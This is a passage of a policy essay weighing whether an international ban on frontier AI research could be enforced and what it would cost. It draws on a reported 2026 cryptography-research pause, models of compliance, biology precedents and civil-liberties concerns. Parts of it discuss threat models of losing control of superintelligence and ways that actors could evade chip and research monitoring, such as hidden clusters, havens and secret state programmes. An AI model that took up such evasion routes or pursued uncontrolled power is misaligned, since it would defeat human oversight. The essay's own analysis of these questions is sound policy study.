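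The exemption is sensible, since a licence requirement can't make a published paper secret again. But it also means that the list would not restrict the methods the field already uses. The wording on open-source exports suggests that a Chinese company might need some kind of licence to release a new model or method openly. If so, China would have an administrative tool for reviewing publications, which is one thing a research ban would need.

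Like China's travel limits, these controls keep technology from foreign rivals while research continues at home, so the government and its companies usually want the same thing. Under a ban, officials would have to use the same controls to stop work their own companies value.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the US government apparently tried to restrict AI research on one narrow subject, the mathematics behind encryption. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that their models were progressing faster than expected in this area. The administration asked the companies to pause, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

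Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that all three companies then paused. It says Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had almost stopped in November. VandeHei, however, writes that it is unclear whether all three paused. On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

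Some sort of pause probably took place, since several news organisations reported one within a week, but its scope is unclear. On 30 November Anthropic published new results on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Either the pause did not cover that subject, or the company had finished the work before the pause began.

The two companies' joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, does not mention a pause. The companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping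 anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

This episode is the best recent evidence that a government can quickly restrict research at leading AI companies. Officials had to persuade only three companies, and the discussions stayed out of the press for months. The companies also had reasons to cooperate, since they use the same encryption as everyone else and were not asked to give up their main business. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking, but he called encryption a special case. A company told to stop improving its training methods would lose far more and might well go to court.

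The government also had no way to check compliance, as far as anyone has reported. The NSA learned about the discoveries because the companies told it. It is now considering rules that would require security clearances and give it a first look at significant findings, but Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Some foreign cryptographers could be barred from seeing their own research if the government classified it.

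Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that caution about publishing a weakness is reasonable because people need time to repair their systems. But she thinks discovery should continue, because people come to trust codes that survive attempts to break them, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is standard among cryptographers.

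Her point about containment also applies to AI. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Geo News, made it more bluntly: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Another part of her case does not carry over. Finding a weakness in a code also helps the defenders, because they can switch to a better one. In MIRI's view, superintelligence allows no such repair, and a discovery mostly brings the danger closer.

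The companies' statement supports them, since two groups found weaknesses independently within months of each other. A third group could do the same, and it might be outside the United States or unwilling to talk to the NSA. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. The best Chinese models are only about three months behind, so a laboratory that kept working could catch up during a pause of that length.

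## Would a ban that some people break still slow progress?

A ban could miss many violations and still slow progress a great deal, if most researchers obeyed it. Inspectors would almost certainly miss some, since nobody knows how to locate every cluster of eight H100s. Critics conclude that a ban meant to last decades would be pointless unless inspectors could find every violation, but they are extending an argument about pauses of a few months, which can fail because one rival keeps working. How much a long ban would slow progress depends on how many people would carry on and how much a few people can achieve without the rest of the field.

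### Why most researchers would probably stop

AI research is now a legal and very well-paid career. Under a ban, people who continued would risk prison. They couldn't publish their results or mention them to a future employer, and investors would have little reason to fund a product that nobody could legally develop. Scher also expects banned research to carry a strong stigma, which could put off even people who thought they would get away with it.

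The MIRI agreement lets each government set its own penalties, as long as they are strong enough to deter violations. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. But in a 2013 review that they cite, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of punishment deters people much more than its severity. So inspectors would have to catch enough people, though not everyone, for others to take the risk seriously. Rewards for informants could help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

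Scher informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to roughly 1–10% of its level before the agreement. Leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people at work. Scher calls the figure speculative, says it depends on how credible enforcement is, and offers no survey or historical comparison to support it.

Compliance with a ban can erode when demand stays high and enforcement is weak. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that Prohibition at first cut American alcohol consumption to about 30%, but that consumption recovered to 60–70% of its earlier level within several years. A research ban should be easier to sustain, because AI researchers need chips, colleagues and years of training, whereas drinkers needed only a supplier.

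### How much slower would progress be?

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as:

(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the technology, I is research effort and θ is a constant. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology improves. λ measures how strongly the pace of progress depends on effort. If λ is 1, halving the effort halves the pace. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so halving the effort reduces the pace by less than half.

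If a ban cuts research effort to a share s of what it would have been, the pace of progress falls to s^λ of its earlier value, and any given advance takes 1/s^λ times as long. With s at 5% and λ at 0.5, the pace falls to 22% of its earlier value, so progress of 3× a year becomes about 1.28× a year. In the earlier example of sixteen hidden H100s, the 5.7-year wait would become about 25 years.

| Effort that remains | Wait if λ = 0.3 | Wait if λ = 0.5 | Wait if λ = 1 |
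|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 years | 18 years | 57 years |
| 5% | 14 years | 25 years | 113 years |
| 1% | 23 years | 57 years | 566 years |

Even the least favourable of these combinations doubles the wait. At 5% of the effort, algorithms would improve 1.56× a year with λ at 0.3, and only 1.06× with λ at 1. If algorithms now improve 10× a year, Ho's best guess, the original wait is 2.7 years, and cutting effort to 5% with λ at 0.5 extends it to only 12 years. If compliance were as poor as in the later years of Prohibition, with 65% of the effort continuing, the 5.7-year wait would grow to 7 years.

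### What is the value of λ?

Nobody has measured λ for frontier AI. The best-documented estimate for software comes from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test proposed changes by having versions of it play each other. Erdil and colleagues compared the program's efficiency gains with the number of tests completed each day and estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. Their estimate for US productivity was 1.33, but the error was too large to rule out zero. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, the central estimates were about 1.4 and 1.5, with ranges from roughly 0.3 to more than 6.

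The ranges are wide because effort and output usually grow together. When both grow steadily, researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from the data, but not λ or β separately. In the US series, effort and output were so closely correlated that 67 years of data were about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations.

Other researchers mostly choose a plausible value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for the whole economy. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4 in one calculation and 0.14 in another, apparently by mistake. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6 for AI software and say they know of no good evidence for it. If the number of researchers changes but their computing power doesn't, they halve it to 0.3, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6.

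For a ban, a λ of 0.6 seems the better of their two figures, because people working in secret would lose most of their chips as well as most of their colleagues. With 5% of the effort remaining, that value gives a wait of 34 years. Very low values are also hard to believe for deep cuts, since a λ of 0.3 would mean that one researcher working alone advances an eighth as fast as a thousand together.

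λ may not even be constant. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams who invent the same algorithm have achieved no more than one. He argues that at any time there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. If AI research is already near that limit, the first people to leave would hardly be missed, and the later departures would cost much more. But Trammell thinks that a simple shortage of research inputs has usually been the more important constraint, which suggests that a cut of 90% or more would do real damage.

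### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model's most serious omission is probably AI systems that could do the work of the people who quit. If hidden projects had enough of these systems, the remaining effort could rise back well above 5%.

It also assumes that progress is smooth. Suppose the field makes one discovery as important as the transformer every five years on average, and the ban cuts that rate to 22% of its previous level. The chance of at least one such discovery within ten years would fall from 86% to 36%, so a government relying on a 25-year delay could still see one in the first decade.

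Other omissions make the ban look weaker than it might be. People who break the law can't read one another's papers. If the remaining 5% of effort were split equally among ten groups that shared nothing, each would advance at 7% of the old pace, and the wait would be 80 years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rivals, and its follower gets 81% of its early progress from what the leader has already discovered. That figure comes from assumptions about how far behind the follower is, not from measurement, but it suggests how much a group might lose when the leaders stop.

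The 5.7-year baseline also assumes that progress would continue at 3× a year even if research effort stopped growing. If ideas in AI became harder to find as quickly as they did in Stockfish, a chess engine for which Erdil and colleagues estimate β at 0.48, the same advance would take about 35 years even if the ban only kept research effort from growing. Chess is a narrow field, and AI may be nothing like it, but preventing growth in AI research could matter nearly as much as shrinking it.

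### What happened when biologists stopped?

Biologists have repeatedly agreed, or been ordered, to stop promising research because of its dangers. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that these experiments could give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or genes from tumour viruses. No violation of the pause is known. After seven months, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, but still ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

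Researchers had strong scientific reasons to continue their recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, but they expected the pause to be short. Compliance became less reliable once labs were racing each other. In 1977 a San Francisco team competing to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

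In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers paused experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but waited a year, and none of them is known to have broken the pause. The two leading groups gave up little by pausing, because they had already made strains that spread between ferrets. The pause stopped further experiments, but in 2012 both groups still published the findings that had caused the alarm.

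In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, rather than relying on a voluntary promise. This halted 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted at least ten. The pause lasted until December 2017. Scientists who depended on federal grants had a strong reason to comply, but the policy did not forbid privately funded work. The main dispute was over what the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that it did not cover a project on bat coronaviruses carried out partly in Wuhan, and critics have contested that decision ever since. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind until they had a new policy, and to end such funding in countries such as China and Iran.

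Human cloning has stayed off-limits for much longer. Scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, and dozens of countries have since banned cloning babies, though the United States has no federal ban. A company linked to a religious sect claimed to have cloned a baby in 2002 but never produced evidence, and no confirmed case has followed. The procedure would be very dangerous for the child, and few people want it, so there is little money or prestige in breaking the rules.

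The best-known defector is He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Chinese rules already prohibited this, but the penalties were weak. He forged an ethics approval, and several foreign scientists who knew of his plans did not alert the authorities. The first two babies had already been born when the public learned of them in November 2018, after a journalist found his trial documents and he announced the result himself. He had wanted scientific fame, and he was sentenced to three years in prison. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but he apparently never started a pregnancy with one.

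The most recent case concerns organisms that don't exist yet. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how 38 scientists warned of the danger. Kate Adamala, one of those who raised the alarm, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave up the project. Some of the scientists now want governments to ban or heavily restrict such research, according to Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*

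Nobody has publicly defied the warning against creating mirror life, but that may not mean much yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years, so today's restraint mostly means not starting a long project. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) warns that preventing it is proving harder than people might think. One reason is that mirror molecules could make useful medicines, and scientists have to decide where that work should stop.

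These cases support Scher's view that most professional scientists obey restrictions, even voluntary ones. They are much weaker evidence for a fall to 1–10% in AI, because only small groups of specialists had to stop, often briefly, and none had to abandon an industry in which a single company earns tens of billions of dollars a year. The harm from a violation also differs, since He Jiankui's affected three children, whereas MIRI fears a single successful AI project could kill everyone.

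### Researchers who move abroad

A scientist can sometimes avoid a restriction by working in another country. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an early form of gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy without his university's permission. He lost his post as division head and some of his federal grants. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, an American start-up, had considered editing human embryos in the United Arab Emirates.

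Cline still had a job and grants in the United States to lose. An AI researcher who moved permanently to a country outside the agreement would have less to fear, especially if that country paid for the research. Open work there could also do more damage than the same amount of secret work. If 5% of the world's effort gathered there and published freely, the wait in the earlier example would be about 25 years, compared with 80 years for ten isolated groups. Researchers on secret projects elsewhere could also read the papers.

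Scher and colleagues consider global enforcement essential. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They think the United States and China together could persuade nearly every other government to join, by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or by threatening sanctions. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

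Such controls would make it hard for a haven to train a frontier model. They would do less to stop research, because a university that already owns eight H100s wouldn't need to import any. A researcher could also stay in their own country and pass ideas to friends in the haven over the internet.

### Governments that cheat

The Soviet government ran Biopreparat, the largest known violation of a ban on biological weapons. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect the Chinese government to cheat on an AI agreement in the same way. They argue that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not have to. China is also behind, so it would gain from any rule that slowed the leader. They compare the cheating they expect to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles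 and to Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They want the United States to deny its rivals chips and manufacturing tools without asking for their consent.

They are right that a company in a democracy has to deal with independent courts, journalists and employees who can resign and talk, while a secret state programme can avoid much of that. But not all their examples show that cheating is impossible to detect. As they acknowledge, other governments knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and chose not to act. The record of Soviet arms control is also mixed. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other side watched. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, citing Russian violations.

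Their alternative is also hard to enforce. They report that three men in Singapore were charged over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. If governments can't reliably control the chips when China opposes the controls, a treaty giving inspectors access to Chinese data centres might reveal more.

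The delay also depends on how much research a cheating state could hide. Suppose a country does 30% of the world's research, and everyone else stops. If it secretly kept all of its own research going, the 5.7-year wait would become about 10 years, with λ at 0.5. If it could hide only a tenth of that research, the wait would be 33 years. A small programme is much easier to keep secret than a whole industry.

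Whether a government would want to cheat depends mainly on what it thinks superintelligence is. Dodge and Hochberg treat advanced AI as a source of national power, so in their view the side that cheats wins. Scher and colleagues expect whoever builds superintelligence to lose control of it, so cheating would be suicidal. If Chinese and American leaders both came to expect that loss of control, they would have much less reason to cheat. If either side still saw AI as a weapon, the agreement would depend on threats to deter cheating.

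### Sanctions and force

Under the MIRI agreement, a government accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to surrender chips or call for sanctions.

Article XII goes much further and would let any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the member would have to try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. It would also have to name its targets and say what would make it stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the rules would apply equally to countries that had never joined.

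Scher and colleagues cite Iran as a precedent. The Security Council imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of its centrifuges, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. After the bombing, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, which made its programme harder to monitor. Attacking data centres in China or the United States would be far more dangerous, because both countries have nuclear weapons. Their governments might also doubt that anyone would carry out such an attack.

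Military force is also poorly suited to stopping algorithmic research. A missile can destroy a data centre that is about to train a dangerous model, but not a method that researchers have already copied elsewhere. To stop a small laboratory, governments would have to rely on police, sanctions or pressure on the host country.

A country could also leave the agreement, which requires twelve months' notice. During that time, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would still be subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be difficult in practice. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and kept its programme despite UN sanctions. They suggest that China and the United States could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's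 chips, but the departing country's researchers would keep their knowledge.

### How long could a ban last?

The agreement has no end date, but its supporters don't expect it to last forever. Gan illustrates one way it could break down with a model in which two rivals pause, but each could secretly resume development. Their stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so the time a cheater needs to catch up with the frozen frontier falls from twelve months at the start to less than six after two years. The other side therefore has less time to respond and must spend more on monitoring. After 18.9 months in the model, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

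Gan took many of his inputs from a fictional scenario, so the exact date means little. In his model, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. The model is more useful for its mechanism, in which extra chips shorten the time a cheater needs to catch up. Better algorithms would do the same, so even a partly effective research ban would give the other side longer to respond.

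Slowing progress would also give the treaty body more time to adjust. Scher and colleagues expect that some progress may be impossible to stop, and want officials to test new models and tighten the limits when necessary. Cutting the chip limit tenfold would offset more than nine years of algorithmic progress at 1.28× a year, compared with about two years at 3×.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a ban would eventually fail. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they write that AI progress "probably can't be stopped completely". They say researchers might discover much more efficient methods, perhaps by studying existing models, or someone might get around the ban. They wouldn't want a permanent ban, because they think it would probably require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities".

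They would use the time to make people more intelligent through biotechnology, in the hope that future researchers could build superintelligence safely at the first attempt. If that meant changing the genes of embryos, 25 years would barely be enough, because a child born in the first year of the ban would be about 25 when the wait ended and would have had little time to become an experienced researcher. Many governments would also have to legalise some form of creating gene-edited babies, which He Jiankui went to prison for doing.

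## What would a ban cost open science and civil liberty?

A ban that lasted 25 years would govern a generation of scientists, most of whom would never mean to break it. Some would still give up lawful projects because they feared that an official might mistake the work for banned research. This chilling effect is separate from the loss of the banned research itself, which is the purpose of the ban.

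### Why people give up lawful work

Suppose a lawful project is worth $50,000 to a computer scientist, and she would pay $1 million to avoid being prosecuted. She will drop the project if she thinks the chance of prosecution is above 5%. Doubling the penalty lowers that cut-off to 2.5%. A vaguely worded ban also raises the chance of prosecution, because nobody can be sure whether a project is legal. Her university might stop the project at an even lower chance, since it would share the penalty but get little of the benefit.

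American rules on dangerous pathogens combined a vague boundary with a heavy penalty. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for possessing a biological agent without a reasonable justification such as "bona fide research" (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). Tomas Foral, a graduate student in Connecticut, kept some anthrax-infected tissue while clearing out a laboratory freezer. According to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, his dean said students learn to save such specimens. Prosecutors charged him with "unjustified possession" anyway, but later dropped the charge in return for community service.

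The "materially advance" test in the MIRI agreement would put AI researchers in a similar position.

### What earlier restrictions cost

**Wartime patents.** During the Second World War, the US Patent Office imposed secrecy on about 11,200 patent applications, roughly one in 25, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. In November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the orders at once. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to measure the harm the secrecy had done.

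Gross compared firms by the share of their wartime patent applications that the patent office had made secret. Firms with a larger share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without a government research contract reacted most. Most of the secrecy orders had ended by then, so this looks partly like a chilling effect, though Gross notes that changing direction a second time may also have been expensive.

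The secrecy also seems to have reduced follow-on work by other inventors for a few years, though not permanently. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Among inventors without government contracts, the secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to be cited by a later patent, after Gross allowed for differences between years and fields. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years later, and after that the gap faded.

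It also kept the secrets fairly well. Technical words from the secret patents hardly appeared in other patents or in books until 1945, when their use jumped.

These orders are the closest legal precedent for a publication ban, but they were milder than a research ban. Inventors could keep working and offer their results to the government, and they had to wait a few years rather than decades. Gross can't rule out that some firms kept inventing but stopped applying for patents.

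**Dangerous pathogens.** Dias and colleagues (2010) studied the pathogen rules by counting how many research papers appeared for each million dollars of US funding. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) gives the averages:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7× |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3× |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (outside the rules) | 26 | 17 | 1.5× |

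Output per dollar also fell 1.5× for the unregulated bacterium, so the rules can't explain the whole decline. Dividing the other declines by 1.5 leaves a fall of about 3.7× for anthrax and 1.5× for Ebola. Even these figures may overstate the rules' effect, because the government spent heavily on biodefence after the anthrax letters and new laboratories take years to publish.

Research on these pathogens did not shrink. More papers appeared each year, and new authors kept arriving, although authors also left at a higher rate than in the comparison field. Controlled AI research, which scientists could continue under supervision, might also become slower and more expensive without stopping. The scale is similar, since more than 13,000 people were registered to work with these pathogens at the end of 2012. But a funding boom made up for the paperwork in pathogen research, and AI researchers under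 a ban probably would not get one.

In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) compared papers that cited the field's founding work with papers on RNA interference, a discovery of about the same age that the policy did not affect. American stem-cell research fell 35–40% below the level they would have expected without the restriction.

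Most of the shortfall came in the first two years, and American output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities found other funding, and some Americans worked with partners in countries with looser rules. A global ban on AI research would try to close both routes. Stem-cell scientists also risked only their grants, and the rule was clear because it depended on whether a cell line existed by the deadline.

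**Scientists of Chinese descent.** In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics concerned failures to disclose Chinese connections on grant forms. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen. One was Gang Chen, an MIT engineer arrested in January 2021. After his arrest his laboratory closed and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

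Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying. The most common reason, given by 84% of this group, was fear of legal liability for a mistake on a form. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to want to avoid federal grants.

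The survey probably exaggerates the effect, as its write-up acknowledges, because frightened people had more reason to answer. It was also run for an advocacy group founded in response to Chen's case. Publication records show a smaller change. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, examines a related set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health. It compares American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues elsewhere abroad. In an early version covering 102,000 scientists, reported in SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, those with Chinese partners published 1.9% fewer papers and received 7.1% fewer citations than the comparison group. More work with Americans or other foreigners did not make up the loss. However, the pandemic began during the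 study period and may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries.

Some of the damage can be seen only in who enters the field. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found in *Building a Wall Around Science* that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to start an American doctorate and 4% less likely to stay after finishing one. Established AI researchers seem to have moved less. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) conclude in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that American strength in AI has lasted and still depends on Chinese talent.

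The China Initiative may be the best guide to how an AI ban would feel to those subject to it. The penalties were severe, and *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026) reports complaints that the line between legitimate and illegitimate exchange with China was far too loosely defined. An AI ban would apply to everyone in the field, but American and Chinese inspectors would be looking for the other country's secret projects, so researchers with ties to both countries would probably attract the most suspicion again.

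### What AI research would lose

The largest loss would be open publication. AI researchers usually post papers and code online, often before anyone has reviewed them. Scher accepts that researchers in high-risk fields would have to have their papers reviewed first and stop sharing code publicly while they work.

Under a ban, outsiders could check far fewer claims. A critic could challenge Scher's 60× estimate, and Scher could answer, because the data were public. Barnett could study 36 innovations only because their inventors had published them. The ban would remove much of the evidence for such estimates, which a treaty body would need to set its own limits. Governments could pay cleared researchers to replace that evidence, but few outsiders could check their work.

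Teaching would suffer as well. A lecturer unsure whether a recent method was legal to explain could leave it out. Students might avoid machine learning altogether, including its uses in medicine and climate science, if choosing the wrong thesis topic could lead to a criminal investigation. Given the Flynn result, Scher and colleagues' hope for little damage outside AI seems optimistic, since students respond to the general atmosphere as well as to the exact rules.

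Fear of the rules could also slow the safety research that is supposed to end the halt. Someone who studies how a network represents ideas, for instance, might discover by accident that half of the network is unnecessary, which would be a forbidden efficiency gain under a strict ban. If she expected trouble for reporting such a finding, she might choose a safer subject. Morse cites a similar warning about the pathogen rules from the biologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, that the rules could hinder work on vaccines and treatments and so leave society more exposed to the diseases the rules were meant to guard against.

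The public would also lose cheaper AI. If the cost of running a model fell by two-thirds each year, a hospital that now pays $100,000 a year would pay about $3,700 after three years. The book's draft restricts gains in how efficiently models run, so the price would fall much more slowly. Small organisations would notice this most. The ban on better AI chips would remove another source of savings.

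### How open is AI research now?

Leading companies already withhold much of what a ban would suppress. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying its most strategic papers on generative AI by six months. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although some of the questions and companies had also changed. Companies disclosed especially little about training data and computing power.

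Companies continued to withhold information in 2026. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, and Anthropic and OpenAI kept code-breaking methods secret. However, OpenAI released its pretraining record, and Chinese companies that publish their models' weights often describe their methods too.

A publication ban would take less from the public than it would have ten years ago, because companies now publish less of their research. Universities and open-weight developers would lose the most, since they do most of the publishing that remains. A legal ban would still restrict more than commercial secrecy does. Under commercial secrecy, employees can change jobs, rivals can rediscover methods, and people can publish ideas they worked out independently without risking prison. The public would learn less about frontier AI under a ban, but governments would learn more, because treaty inspectors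 would read company code that no outsider sees today.

Sanctions law has already limited which papers an AI conference would accept. In March 2026 NeurIPS announced that it would not take papers from organisations under US sanctions. According to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*, the rule effectively excluded the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, and China's largest federation of scientists and engineers announced a boycott. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that senior researchers resigned from the conference and that the China Computer Federation urged its members to stay away unless the rule changed.

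The law had not required such a broad rule. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and explained that its handbook had linked to a government tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, after a misunderstanding with its lawyers. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the new link leads to a list of sanctioned people and companies. Organisations that the law does cover are still excluded.

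No official had asked for the wider exclusion, so this was an institutional chilling effect. NeurIPS could correct it because it had a definite list to check. A conference trying to apply the MIRI agreement would have no such list, and its lawyers would have good reason to keep rejecting borderline papers.

### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, and Matthew Barnett of Mechanize have argued that enforcement would threaten freedom far beyond science. In 2023 Belrose warned that the world government needed for such a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Barnett thought an indefinite pause would probably require "a worldwide police state" to keep it from eventually failing. They expect research to move to countries with looser rules and better algorithms to make dangerous AI possible on personal computers. Governments would then, they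 argue, have to control what people everywhere did at home.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that centralises AI chips, monitors training and tracks researchers, but they argue that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. A halt would give societies time to build institutions that could prevent this. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts nuclear publications.

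How much surveillance a ban needs depends largely on how long it lasts. In the earlier example, a home computer could train a dangerous model after nine or ten years if algorithms improved 3× a year. If a ban left 5% of the research effort and slowed progress to 1.28× a year, reaching that point would take 41 to 46 years. If algorithms were improving 10× a year before the ban, the same cut in research would make it about 20 years. Officials would have to keep lowering the chip limit during that time, but they could mostly watch data centres, chip owners and some tens of thousands of researchers until home computers became powerful enough. That would be a serious intrusion for those researchers, but far less surveillance than in a police state.

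Governments have also blocked technologies for decades with ordinary law. American utilities started almost no new nuclear plants for about thirty years because of regulation and high costs, and nobody had to search private homes. But a reactor is much harder to hide than a computer, so the comparison applies only while dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. The objection is right about a permanent ban, as Yudkowsky and Soares accept.

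MIRI's reply has weaknesses too. It assumes that someone could control a superintelligence, but MIRI's main argument for the halt is that nobody can, so the reply is aimed at people who are more optimistic about control. Anyone who expects slow progress, as Matthew Barnett does, also has less reason to accept new police powers now to prevent a concentration of power that may be far off. And governments could limit a company's power through licensing or public ownership, without restricting research.

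Governments could still use existing AI for surveillance during a halt. The United States and China would supervise the facilities that house large clusters, and both would gain new grounds for questioning scientists. In a country without independent courts, the government could easily imprison a critic by charging them with secret AI research. The precedents Scher and colleagues list are not very reassuring, since the United States has a history of abusing its surveillance powers. In 2015 a federal appeals court found that the NSA had collected Americans' phone records in bulk without legal authority.

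Still, the reply is strong if superintelligence is a few years away, because a government can repeal a bad law but might never recover from a takeover by whoever controlled such a system. A ban of two or three decades looks compatible with a free society if it doesn't extend monitoring to home computers. Governments would need to promise this in advance, and accept that the ban would have to end or change once home computers became dangerous.

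### Which safeguards would help?

Scher warns that officials could misuse the monitoring for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could do harm by applying the rules badly. Scher and colleagues propose shared control between countries, narrow powers and transparency.

**Narrow scope** helps only if the boundary is also clear. A short rule that depends on the word "materially" could frighten more people than a longer list of named methods. A cut-off date, as in the stem-cell policy, could be a simple improvement. If the treaty allowed people to study and teach every method published before it took effect, lecturers and most programmers would have little to fear. People would keep using methods that inspectors might prefer to suppress, but published methods would be impossible to recall anyway.

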